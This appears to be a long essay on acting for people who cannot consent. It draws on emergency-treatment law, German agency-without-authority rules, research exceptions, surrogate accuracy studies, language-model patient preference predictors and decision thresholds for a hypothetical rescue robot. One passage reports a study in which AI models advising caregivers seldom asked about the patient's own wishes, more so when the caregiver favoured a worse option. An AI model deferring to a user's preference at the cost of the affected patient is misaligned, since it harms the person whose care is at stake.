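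Rescuers may also have to look for someone else to ask. Under *Shine v. Vega*, the jury decides whether the doctor did enough, in the circumstances, to get consent from the patient or a family member. In *Ksypka v. Cox*, which concerned a man found unconscious at a YMCA, the court said the exception covers a life-threatening situation in which the person cannot consent and no family member is available to consent for them.

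American lawyers apply the exception more narrowly than Lord Goff applied necessity. LSU Law calls it an abuse to use the exception for routine care of people who will never regain capacity, and says they should have a legal guardian instead. It also warns that there is no legal justification for waiting until a patient who has refused treatment falls unconscious and then treating her. A machine that hears a refusal therefore has to record it and pass it on to whoever takes over.

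### Managing another person's affairs

Many continental legal systems have general rules on uninvited help, which go back to the Roman doctrine of *negotiorum gestio*, or managing another's affairs. Lord Goff noted in *Re F* that the Roman version assumed the owner was away from home for a long time and did not require an emergency. The modern German version covers property and errands as well as bodies, so it applies to many things a software agent might do.

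In a hypothetical case, a woman sees water running out from under the door of a neighbour who is abroad, and pays a plumber to break in and stop the leak. Sections 677 to 684 of the German Civil Code cover this case from start to finish. The translation provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice calls the woman the "voluntary agent" and the neighbour the "principal".

1. She must do the job as the neighbour's interests require, taking account of his real or "putative" intent (section 677). An older translation of the German Civil Code's *Agency without specific authorisation* calls this his "presumed will". If she knows that he treasures the old front door, she should have the plumber go in through a cheap window.
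2. If stepping in was against his real or presumed will, and she ought to have realised this, she must pay for the resulting damage, however carefully she did the work (section 678).
3. His objection does not count if, without her help, he would have failed to meet in time a duty whose fulfilment is in the public interest, or a legal duty to support someone (section 679). Securing a wall that is about to fall into the street would probably qualify.
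4. If she acts to ward off an imminent danger to him, she is liable only for intentional harm and gross negligence (section 680).
5. She must tell him as soon as is appropriate. If waiting would not be dangerous, she must then wait for his decision (section 681).
6. She can reclaim her expenses if stepping in matched both his interests and his real or presumed will (section 683). According to an overview by the University of Cologne, what she needed to spend depends on how things looked beforehand, so she can recover money that turns out to have been wasted. If stepping in did not match his interests and will, he has to hand over only what he gained, unless he later approves of what she did (section 684).

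The code separates the decision to step in from the way the agent does the work, and an agent who wrongly decides to step in can be liable even if the work is flawless. Section 680 can limit that liability. In a teaching case from the University of Göttingen, a man who has been drinking drives on someone else's behalf but against that person's will. This is at least negligent, but if he was trying to avert a danger, he is liable only if he was grossly negligent.

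The duty to notify and wait is probably the most useful rule for software. Suppose an agent tidying a shared folder finds a colleague's files that look obsolete. Waiting until Monday does no harm, so under the German rule the agent should message the colleague and leave the files alone. If the disk were about to fill up and corrupt everyone's work, the agent could move the files first and tell her afterwards. Deleting them would be hard to defend in either case, since moving them averts the danger just as well.

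### Research on patients who cannot consent

Emergency treatment is normally meant to do what is best for one patient. A clinical trial is also meant to find out what works, and it may assign the patient's treatment at random. But doctors cannot learn how best to treat cardiac arrest or severe head injury without studying people who are unable to consent.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration allowed emergency research without consent under what its *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996) calls a "narrow exception." *Research Without Consent* (2003) reports that the regulations ended a moratorium that had essentially shut down resuscitation research for almost four years, though researchers at first used them infrequently and reported many obstacles.

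The conditions are demanding. Suppose a team wants paramedics to test a new drug on people whose seizures will not stop. Under eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, which is section 50.24 of title 21 of the federal regulations, an ethics board must approve the trial with the agreement of a physician who has no part in it. The board has to find that:

- the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial is necessary to find out whether the drug is safe and effective;
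- the patients cannot consent because of their condition, the paramedics must give the drug before they could get a legal representative's consent, and the team has no reasonable way to identify future patients in advance;
- the drug may directly benefit the patients who receive it, animal and other preclinical studies support this, and the risks are reasonable;
- the team could not practicably carry out the trial without the exception.

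The team must also work out, from scientific evidence, how long it has before treatment would come too late. Within that time it must try to reach each patient's legal representative and, if feasible, ask for consent. If no representative is reasonably available, it must try, where feasible, to find a family member and ask whether they object. A relative who objects can keep the patient out of the trial, even without the authority to consent for her.

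Before the trial begins, the team must also consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which patients will come, and must publicly disclose its plans, the risks and the expected benefits. An independent committee monitors the data throughout. As soon as feasible, the team must tell the patient, or someone acting for her if she is still incapacitated, that she was enrolled and can leave at any time without penalty. After the trial, it must publish the results and the patients' demographics.

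Community consultation lets people raise objections the researchers missed while the plan can still change, and publicity lets outsiders criticize the study before anyone is enrolled. But consultation is not consent. The regulation sets no minimum level of support for a trial, and the people at a public meeting cannot give up the rights of a stranger who has a seizure the following month.

### Could a machine meet these conditions?

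All these rules excuse a rescuer only when asking was not practicable. This may be harder to show for a robot with a radio than for a passer-by. Lord Goff remarked that modern communications had overcome the difficulty that once allowed ships' masters to act for distant owners. Similarly, a rescue robot with a working link can refer the decision to a doctor, who would usually be a more appropriate person to make it. People under the rubble cannot answer a robot that has no microphone or loudspeaker, but that is a poor reason to excuse it from asking, because its designers created the obstacle.

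Judging capacity is probably the hardest task. A machine can detect that someone is breathing and not responding, but the cases of Shine and Miller depended on whether a frightened or drunk person understood what was happening. The presumption of capacity in English law suggests that if someone clearly refuses help and the machine has no good evidence that they lack capacity, it should stop and call a human. Under this rule, a confused person will sometimes refuse help and die before the human arrives.

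A machine also has to look for refusals and for people who could speak for the casualty. Section 678 of the German Civil Code makes an agent liable for missing what she ought to have realised. A machine might search a register faster than any paramedic, so it arguably ought to find more than a bystander would. But every such robot would need access to strangers' medical files. Where there is no record, the rescuer has to predict what the person would want.

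The best-interests test is difficult to apply to a robot because the law judges whether a particular decision-maker acted reasonably or held a reasonable belief. When a robot decides, a court would probably look at the people who designed, approved and operated it. They made the important choices months earlier for a whole class of casualties, whereas the Mental Capacity Act requires the decision-maker to consider one person's circumstances. It is also unclear whose professional opinion the *Bolam* test would refer to. Doctors have established views about amputating a limb in the field, but there is no comparable body of opinion on letting a machine decide to do it.

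The rules for emergency research fit this situation better because they cover decisions people make in advance about patients nobody can yet identify. A city planning to deploy rescue robots could have an independent board review the robots' decision rules, consult residents of the districts where the robots would work, publish the expected risks, and have outsiders monitor the results. The trapped woman still would not have consented, but people with no stake in the product would have examined the rule that led to the loss of her leg. The research rules fit self-driving cars less well because the exception requires a prospect of direct benefit to the people enrolled, and a pedestrian may not benefit from a car that passes her.

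Limits on what a rescuer may do are easier to build in. Engineers can restrict a robot to what is needed until the person can decide, have it prefer reversible actions, and make it keep a complete log. Telling one casualty's family afterwards is straightforward, but it is much harder to notify several hundred unidentified passers-by whom a machine has exposed to a small risk.

The reduced liability that German law offers in emergencies should probably not extend to the companies that make these machines. It makes sense for a neighbour who sees smoke, because she has seconds to think and might not help at all if an honest mistake could ruin her. But an engineer who writes a robot's rule for cutting through a door has time to test it and colleagues to check it, so the urgency at the scene does not excuse a careless rule.

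## How well can an absent person's choice be predicted?

A rescuer who relies on presumed consent is making a prediction that may be wrong. Hospitals face this problem constantly. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to decide when a key treatment decision was due. Many of them had left no instructions, so doctors turned to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, to decide for them. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should choose what this particular patient would have chosen.

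### How well do relatives predict?

An unconscious patient cannot confirm whether her husband predicted her wishes correctly, so researchers test people who can still answer. In one typical scenario, a patient is asked to imagine that a stroke has left her in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, and that she is unlikely to wake. She says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and her surrogate predicts her answer without hearing it.

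*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand did no better than those who hadn't. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three researchers, reports that several studies found doctors even less accurate than relatives. The researchers also suspect that surrogates are right less than 68% of the time in real decisions, when they are grieving and under stress.

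Later work has not changed the average much. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies on cognitive impairment, gives agreement rates from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had talked to the patient about her preferences were considerably more accurate, and in a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew*, a later study of older couples, casts some doubt on the benefit of discussion. It cites evidence that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know", which would mean that they can increase a surrogate's confidence without improving accuracy.

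Some errors come from the surrogate's own outlook. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. It also suggests that some mistakes reflect different attitudes to risk. A husband might know exactly what his wife values and still misjudge how much she would risk to keep it. This matters for the trapped woman, who faces a choice about whether to risk her life to keep her leg.

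### Why high accuracy can mean little

A surrogate can score well by giving the answer most people would give. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* presented 200 pairs of patients and surrogates with several choices, including whether the patient would want tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment. The table compares the surrogates with a rule that predicts the most popular answer for every patient. The figures for the rule and for the minority were calculated from the study's counts.

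| Choice | Surrogates correct | "Same answer for everybody" correct | Patients with the minority preference whom surrogates identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| tPA or a clot-removal procedure | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| tPA or a standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

In all three scenarios the surrogates would have scored higher by ignoring everything they knew about the patient.

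Researchers correct for this with *kappa*, which is 0 when two sets of answers match only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they match perfectly. In the first scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes to tPA. If their answers were unrelated, they would still match 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). They actually matched 96% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.18. In a fourth scenario, about joining a trial with an adaptive design, kappa was −0.02. Overall agreement across the study was 76.5%, but that figure isn't corrected for chance.

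### Predicting from other people's choices

If relatives mostly reproduce the popular answer, a formula might predict patients' choices as well as they do. In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very crude formula based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. On scenarios from the earlier surrogate studies, the formula was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68%.

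The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a full proposal in 2014, under the name *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about their background, attitudes and experiences, and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose from traits such as age, sex, education and religion. As Funer and Hempeler explain, Rid and Wendler saw three possible uses for the estimate. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, determine treatment unless a surrogate objected, or determine treatment unless there were compelling reasons to think the estimate contradicted the patient's values.

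Relatives may accept predictions of a patient's preferences only if they keep control of the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should control how the decision is made. The other five would not use a predictor because they decided by the patient's best interests. So some real decisions probably depart from the patient's wishes even though nobody predicted those wishes wrongly.

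### A model of one person

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor, the P4, that would learn from the individual patient. The paper describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. The P4 might predict that S would want it even if a population model predicted that most young women like her would not.

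The P4 would start from a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more of it. Engineers would then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further, on text that S wrote or that describes her, such as emails, health records and answers to medical questionnaires. They could give the medical material more weight by running more rounds of training on it than on, for example, her shopping history. The finished model would estimate which treatment she would want, how strongly and with what certainty, and also how she would want others to make the decision.

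Earp and colleagues set a low bar for the personalized patient preference predictor (P4) in 2024. They wrote that surrogate accuracy "seems to hover around chance", so a P4 need only be somewhat better. If chance means a coin toss, their description is hard to reconcile with surrogates' 68% accuracy. It is fairer if chance means the agreement expected from how common each answer is, which kappa corrects for. But the stroke results then suggest that the P4 should be compared mainly with always predicting the most popular answer.

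### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that, by April 2026, their team had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest to a real test is Starke and colleagues' *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. Starke and colleagues trained three models: one on demographic data, one on information that health records are likely to contain, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. Each predicted whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and accuracy reached 70.6% on people whose data had not been used in training.

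This result gives relatives reason to worry, but it is modest. It concerns a single yes-or-no question, and partners are a weak baseline. How much the model has learned depends on what share of participants wanted CPR. If 65% did, answering yes for everybody would come within six percentage points of the best model's accuracy.

Other reported figures are higher but less informative. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* reports that GPT-4 predicted a patient's choice between two kidney transplants 75.5% of the time when given one earlier choice, and 78.2% when given three. But the 605 patients were simulated, and a statistical model of preferences generated their choices. GPT-4 can evidently pick up a pattern from a few examples, but real people's choices may be less regular. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an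 early prototype. This figure comes from the developers and means little without the number of participants and the score from always predicting the most popular answer.

Earp and colleagues also point to a language model that learned from interviews and then predicted people's general attitudes almost as reliably as people repeat their own answers two weeks later. They expect this ability to carry over to medical choices but accept that only experiments can show whether it does.

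The data that researchers use to train and test these models is flawed. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* found, in a Swiss survey of older adults, that people who overestimated the chance of surviving CPR were more likely to want it. A model that predicts their answers perfectly may still mispredict what they would choose if they knew the odds. Medical records are also a poor guide to patients' wishes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders on file matched what patients said they wanted in only 30.2% of cases, so a model trained on such orders would partly learn the hospital's practices.

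Nobody can fully check a prediction in a real case, because the patient may die or, if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people shortly before they lose capacity and comparing the model's predictions with what they say at the time. That would come closer to the real situation than a questionnaire for healthy volunteers, though it would still miss people who lose capacity without warning, such as someone injured in a building collapse.

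### People who differ from the majority

In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A model that predicts refusal for everybody would be right about three quarters of these people and wrong about the rest. Its errors would be more common in some cultural and religious groups than in others, because their preferences about end-of-life treatment differ systematically. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledged that their formula could not account for these differences. Several of the surrogates interviewed about predictors worried that predictions might be biased against minority groups and that hospitals might use them to deny expensive care.

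Adding religion and similar traits to the model helps people who think like the rest of their group, but not those who dissent. The P4 is meant to help dissenters, but Starke and the ethicist Ralf Jox have objected that a fine-tuned language model might default to the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how engineers fine-tune the model, and that testing will show how serious the problem is.

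Developers could address this by publishing accuracy separately for people with the less common preference, since a single average cannot show how well a predictor does for them. The surrogates in the stroke study identified very few of these people, so a predictor might compare well with relatives even for this group.

### Reasons, old data and privacy

Some critics object even to accurate prediction. They hold that a decision made for someone should rest on reasons she would recognise as her own, and that "most women your age refuse" is not such a reason. Earp and colleagues answer with the example of a grandfather who would not want treatment in a coma if his chance of full mental recovery were below 25%. They argue that knowing this helps his family even if they never learn why. They add that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could cite evidence. In their example, it cites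 a 1990 email that a man named John wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying he would never want to live unable to communicate.

The email is worth having because John's family can read it and judge it for themselves. The grandfather's case is less convincing. Enoch's examples of anxious and religious patients suggest that the reason for a refusal matters, and a prediction alone doesn't include that reason.

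*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a model is unnecessary when the record contains evidence like John's email, which a family could use without it, and unhelpful when the record contains only holiday photos and shopping, which give it little to personalise a prediction with. The first claim seems to overlook the time a search can take, since a relative could spend weeks looking for an email that a program could find in seconds. But a good search engine would solve that problem, and the family could then do the predicting.

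The ethicist Jeffrey Bishop objects that a model built from past records cannot allow for a spiritual awakening or for the influence of love. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also work from memories, and that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could include messages from last week, whereas a written directive may be many years old. This is a good answer if the relative has lost touch with the patient, but a weaker one if the relative is, for example, a wife who sees the patient every day and would have noticed the change.

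To protect privacy, Earp and colleagues want people to give permission in advance and say which material the model may use. If someone never did so, a surrogate could give permission, or the engineers could use only public material. The model could also run on a local computer to prevent leaks, but a family could still learn things from private correspondence that its author never wanted them to know.

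None of this would help the trapped woman at present. The robot cannot identify her, so it could use only a population model based on what its sensors can detect, such as her approximate age. A personalised model would have to exist before the building collapsed, which means a city would have to build one for every resident, though nearly all of them will never need rescuing. This would seriously intrude on residents' privacy, and nobody has yet demonstrated the accuracy it is meant to provide.

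### How sure must the robot be?

However the robot predicts the woman's choice, it needs a rule for acting on the prediction. Let *p* be the probability that she would choose immediate rescue if she knew both survival rates. Let *A* be the loss if the robot frees her immediately when she would have chosen to wait, and *B* the loss if it makes her wait when she would have chosen immediate rescue. The loss is zero if the robot does what she would have chosen.

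If the robot frees her, it goes against her wish with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A*. If it waits, the expected loss is *pB*. Freeing her is better when (1 − *p*)*A* is smaller than *pB*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If *A* is 6 and *B* is 4, the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. At *p* = 0.7, the expected loss is 1.8 (0.3 × 6) for freeing her and 2.8 (0.7 × 4) for waiting, so the robot frees her. At *p* = 0.5, the expected loss is 3 for freeing her and 2 for waiting, so the robot waits, even though it assigns both answers the same probability.

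The result depends as much on *A* and *B*, which someone has to choose, as on *p*. They can be set using the same scale as before, on which death is 0 and life with both legs is 1. A woman who values life with one leg at 0.6 loses 0.13 if the robot frees her against her wish (0.70 − 0.57). A woman who values it at 0.9 loses 0.155 if the robot makes her wait (0.855 − 0.70). These losses lower the threshold to about 0.46, so at *p* = 0.5 the robot would free her. Designers who prefer 6 and 4 may think that cutting off someone's leg against her wish is a wrong in addition to the worse outcome. That view is reasonable, but they should state it.

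Using a predictor's overall accuracy as *p* would also be a mistake, because the robot needs to know how often predictions of a particular choice are correct. In the stroke study, only one of the five surrogates who predicted that the patient would refuse tPA was right, although surrogates in that scenario were 96% accurate overall. Five is a very small sample, but it illustrates how the two rates can differ. The tests so far mostly concern resuscitation and life support, and give little guidance on how people weigh keeping a leg against a 25-percentage-point higher chance of survival. Any *p* the robot used today would therefore be closer to its designer's guess than to a measurement.

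### What the formula leaves out

Suppose the woman had signed a valid refusal of amputation, even at the risk of her life. In the formula, her refusal can count only as evidence. It might lower *p* to 0.02 rather than zero, since she may have changed her mind. But a designer horrified by avoidable deaths could set *A* at 6 and *B* at 594. The threshold would then be 0.01, which is below *p*, so the robot would amputate.

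Setting *A* very high does not solve the problem. The formula applies *A* to every woman who would have refused, whether or not anyone knows it, so a huge *A* would stop the robot from freeing almost anybody whose wishes were uncertain. A known refusal differs in kind from a low probability of agreement. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that a person makes a decision by signing one. If they are right, a valid refusal that covers the situation rules out amputation before the robot calculates anything. English law treats such refusals the same way. Probabilities can still help when it is unclear whether the refusal is valid or covers a collapsed building.

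Buchanan and Brock's point also suggests a better use for predictors. Some commentators on the P4 have proposed that it fill in a draft directive while the person is well, so that she can correct and approve it. Once she approves the draft, it is her own decision rather than a prediction. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes an early experiment in this direction. Participants went through five CPR scenarios with an agent built on GPT-4o, and their answers in each round shaped its later prompts.

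The formula also assumes that there is a fact about what the woman would choose. She may never have thought about it, and her answer might depend on whether the robot told her that 95 in 100 people survive immediate rescue or that 5 in 100 die. If so, no amount of data would yield a correct value of *p*.

Finally, the formula compares freeing her with waiting and ignores the option of asking someone. AI systems seem prone to the same oversight. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) found that models advising people who cared for elderly patients asked about the patient's own preferences, or recommended checking them, in only 2.4% of responses under neutral conditions and 14.1% when the caregiver favoured an inferior option. If a neighbour is standing by the rubble, a rescue robot should ask what the woman has said about such things before it estimates what she would say.

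## What should change when new information arrives?

A rescuer acting for someone who cannot answer has to rely on what is known at the time, and that can change within minutes. In the trapped woman's case, the robot might learn new facts, such as how far away the surgeon is, or find out about her wishes from a relative or a card in her wallet. She might also wake up and become able to decide.

News about the facts can change which option she would choose, even if her values stay the same. Suppose the surgeon gets stuck in traffic, and her chance of living if the robot waits falls from 70% to 50%, while her chance if it frees her stays at 95%. Waiting was the better choice for anyone who valued life with one leg at less than about 0.74 of life with both, but that threshold is now about 0.53 (0.50 divided by 0.95). A woman who put the value at 0.6 would have chosen to wait, but would now choose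 to be freed. The robot therefore has to re-estimate her choice as well as her chances. When an action affects many people, the robot may also learn from such news which of them will lose by it, which is a separate problem.

### A relative's report

Suppose the surgeon is on schedule again, and the robot estimates a 0.8 probability that the trapped woman would choose immediate rescue. With the losses of 6 and 4 used earlier, it should free her if that probability is above 0.6. Before it starts cutting, her brother arrives and says she once told him she would risk death to keep her leg.

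How far this should move the estimate depends on how likely such a report would be in each case. Say it has a probability of 0.05 if she would choose to be freed and 0.5 if she would not. Among 1,000 women like her, 800 would choose to be freed, and the robot would hear this report about 40 of them. The other 200 would choose to wait, and it would hear the report about 100 of them. Of the 140 women with such a report, only 40 would want to be freed. In symbols:

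*p* = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.04 / 0.14 ≈ 0.29

This is well below 0.6, so the robot should now wait. The expected loss is about 4.3 if it frees her and 1.1 if it waits.

The brother's report has this effect because it describes something specific she said. His opinion that she would rather wait would be weaker evidence. Relatives in the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed were right 68% of the time. If he were that accurate whichever option she would choose, his opinion would lower the probability from 0.8 to about 0.65, and the robot should still free her. Whoever speaks to him should therefore ask what she said, when, and what she was talking about.

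The robot can also easily count the same evidence twice. If her mother repeats the story and the robot treats it as a second independent report, the probability falls to about 0.04. But if both of them are remembering the same remark from one dinner, the probability should stay close to 0.29.

### When is it worth waiting to find out?

Now suppose no relative has arrived, but a police officer has found the brother's phone number. The *expected value of information* is the amount by which finding something out reduces the expected loss, averaged over everything one might learn. The calculation for the phone call is as follows.

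1. Without the call, the robot frees her, with an expected loss of 1.2 (0.2 × 6).
2. There is a 14% chance that the brother reports her remark. The robot would then wait, with an expected loss of about 1.14.
3. There is an 86% chance that he reports nothing of the kind. The probability that she would choose to be freed then rises to about 0.88, and the robot frees her, with an expected loss of about 0.70.
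4. The average loss with the call is 0.76 (0.14 × 1.14 + 0.86 × 0.70), so the call is worth 0.44.

The robot has to compare this with the expected loss from delay. Suppose each minute she spends under the beam before being freed adds 0.04 to the loss. The robot ends up freeing her in 86% of cases, so each minute of delay adds about 0.034 to the expected loss, and the call is worth making if it takes less than about 13 minutes. If the officer can phone while the robot is still clearing rubble, the call adds no delay.

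Information that could not change the decision has no value in this calculation. Phoning a relative who can only guess would be pointless here, because even a guess that she would rather wait leaves the probability at 0.65.

Hearing from the woman would gain the full 1.2, but she may not wake. If there is a one-in-four chance that she will wake within ten minutes, waiting gains 0.30 on average but loses 0.38, so the robot should go ahead. If the chance is one in two, waiting gains 0.60 and loses 0.36, so the robot should wait.

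These figures help explain why irreversible steps need stronger grounds. A probability of 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.6, but amputating immediately has an expected loss of 1.2, compared with about 0.93 for making a five-minute call first. The threshold doesn't account for the option of waiting a few minutes and deciding again, which amputation removes. If nobody can learn anything more in time, that option has no value, and irreversibility adds nothing to the calculation. Delay can also be irreversible, since she might die during the call.

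The American rule on emergency research (eCFR) requires researchers to summarise their attempts to reach representatives and relatives for the ethics board's continuing review. Rescue robots could keep a similar record, which would show whether their operators were trying to reach the representatives or relatives of the people affected.

### When she can answer

Suppose the robot is preparing to cut when the woman opens her eyes and mumbles "no". She may be refusing the amputation, or she may not know where she is. The robot should stop anything irreversible, continue with whatever else keeps her alive, and put her in contact with a doctor who can find out whether she understands her situation.

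If she does, the doctor should tell her what the robot has done so far, what it was about to do and why, and what her chances are either way. The robot should then follow her answer rather than average it with the earlier estimate of 0.8, which was only a substitute for an answer nobody could get. She also needs a real chance to stop the rescue, so designers should build in points where the robot can pause after it has started cutting, and put the irreversible steps as late as they safely can.

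A refusal is harder to deal with when the person is frightened and may not be thinking clearly. In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) discusses Jessica, who planned to swing off a cliff on a rope and told her boyfriend earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge she was terrified and begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway. Sun argues that he wronged her, because people must be able to revoke consent to what others do to their bodies, even in a panic. Tom Dougherty disagrees about some such cases. He thinks that if a patient agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop, the surgeon may continue, because pain and fear have distorted the patient's judgment.

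Sun argues for a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it, because acting on someone's body without permission is a serious wrong and holding back after receiving permission is not a comparable one. This is convincing on a cliff, where the worst result of holding back is a missed jump, but less so under a collapsed building, where holding back could kill a woman who is merely confused. However, Jessica's boyfriend had her earlier instruction, while the robot has only a prediction. Even on Dougherty's view, it would have no earlier decision by the trapped woman to set against her "no". The robot therefore has a strong reason to pause at any apparent refusal, though a doctor who finds that the woman cannot understand her situation may still have to decide for her.

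### Asking afterwards

Emergency researchers often enrol patients who cannot consent, then seek consent as soon as the patient or a representative can give it. This practice, known as *deferred consent*, is often needed because about 90% of intensive care patients lack the capacity to consent on admission, according to *Enhancing communication with bereaved relatives about emergency and critical care trials (ENHANCE)*.

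The European Union's rule, *Clinical trials in emergency situations*, allows enrolment without prior consent only if the investigator knows of no earlier objection by the patient and the trial adds minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. The team must then seek consent without undue delay for the patient to stay in the trial. If a representative agrees, the team must still ask the patient once she is able to decide. It must also tell anyone who refuses that they can object to the use of the trial data. The American rule requires less, since the patient stays in the trial unless someone withdraws her.

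Some teams also give people an early chance to refuse. In a Dutch sepsis trial described in *FLUid management and InDividualized resuscitation in Sepsis (FLUIDS)*, staff tell the patient or a representative about the study on arrival whenever possible. They enrol the patient if neither refuses aloud, and seek written consent later. A rescue robot could similarly announce what it is about to do, in case the casualty can hear.

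Most people asked for consent afterwards give it, at least when the risk is low. *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* (Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues, 2026) describes two Canadian studies in which patients with severe head injuries or cardiac arrest had an extra brain scan soon after reaching hospital, which carried little risk but could not help them directly. Of 291 eligible patients, the researchers later obtained consent for 252, while five families refused and the ethics board waived consent for the other 34. Only 51 of the 252 consents came from the patients. The researchers did not ask relatives beforehand, even those at the bedside, because a delay would have spoiled the measurements. The low risk may excuse that, but it would be a poor model for a robot about to perform an amputation.

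*Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about a much riskier Dutch trial, in which some patients in cardiac arrest were connected to a machine that took over the work of the heart and lungs. Years later, 26 of 32 survivors and relatives approved of how the researchers had enrolled the patients, and three objected. Seven said they had not been aware of the trial. At the hospitals surveyed, 57 of the 88 patients had died before anyone could ask for consent, and only eight of their relatives answered. More than half of the answers came from survivors or their families, although only 17 patients had survived. Bereaved relatives were not noticeably more critical, but so few answered that the survey could easily have missed a difference.

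Approval depends heavily on risk and what people understand. Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd (2022), in *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, reviewed 27 studies and found that acceptance fell as risk rose in every study that compared hypothetical risks. In one small survey about a trial of clot removal after a stroke, 78% opposed the way patients had been enrolled. Some patients wrongly assumed doctors had chosen their treatment purely for their benefit, and opinions became much less favourable once people realised the trial had assigned treatments at random. Approval based on this kind of misunderstanding means little, so researchers have to explain what happened before asking whether the patient minds.

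*Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* reports the closest thing to a test of presumed consent. In a low-risk Australian study, 95.6% of the participants surveyed said they would have agreed if asked beforehand. But they answered afterwards, knowing they had survived.

Deferred consent works best when the person can still stop the intervention. A patient who refuses can leave a trial and perhaps have her data withdrawn. But asking the trapped woman for consent a week after her leg was amputated would give her no control over the amputation, even though it would show respect and might reveal a mistake.

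### Does later approval justify the rescue?

If the woman later says that the robot was right to free her, her approval might count as consent. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that consent given afterwards can have the same moral force as consent given beforehand. On his view, consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. For example, a graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and then asked his permission. Chwang had no wish to be cited, but he told the student he didn't mind, and he counts this as consent.

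Being glad about the outcome is different. Chwang discusses another philosopher's example, in which a gang knocks you out and so keeps you off a plane that later explodes. In his own example, a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it. In both cases you may be delighted with the outcome and still demand compensation, because the gang and the prankster didn't know they were helping you and did so only by luck.

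One objection to Chwang is that the person may die before approving, so whether the rescuer acted rightly would depend on chance. He replies that we can judge rescuers either by what actually happens or by what they could reasonably expect, as long as we judge prior and subsequent consent the same way. He concedes that if we judge by reasonable expectation, then strictly speaking the expectation justifies the act and the later consent does not. This seems the better standard for a rescuer, who has to decide before knowing the outcome. But it makes subsequent consent very similar to presumed consent, except that the rescuer predicts an answer the person will give instead of one they would give if they could be asked.

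Suppose a robot frees a woman when the probability that she would want this is 0.8, and she later says she would rather have waited. The robot's decision was reasonable, although it turned out badly for her. Now suppose a second robot ignores a report from another woman's brother that lowers the probability to 0.29. It frees her, and she is grateful. That decision was reckless, and the robot was lucky that she approved. Even if she forgives what happened, her gratitude is no reason to leave the robot's software unchanged.

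Even when a system can foresee that people will approve of an intervention, their approval can be a misleading guide, because the intervention may help to produce it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a harmless case in which she works on a paper instead of going to the cinema because she knows she will be glad tomorrow that she did. She then imagines a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby. The girl can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it, but she should still wait until she is older.

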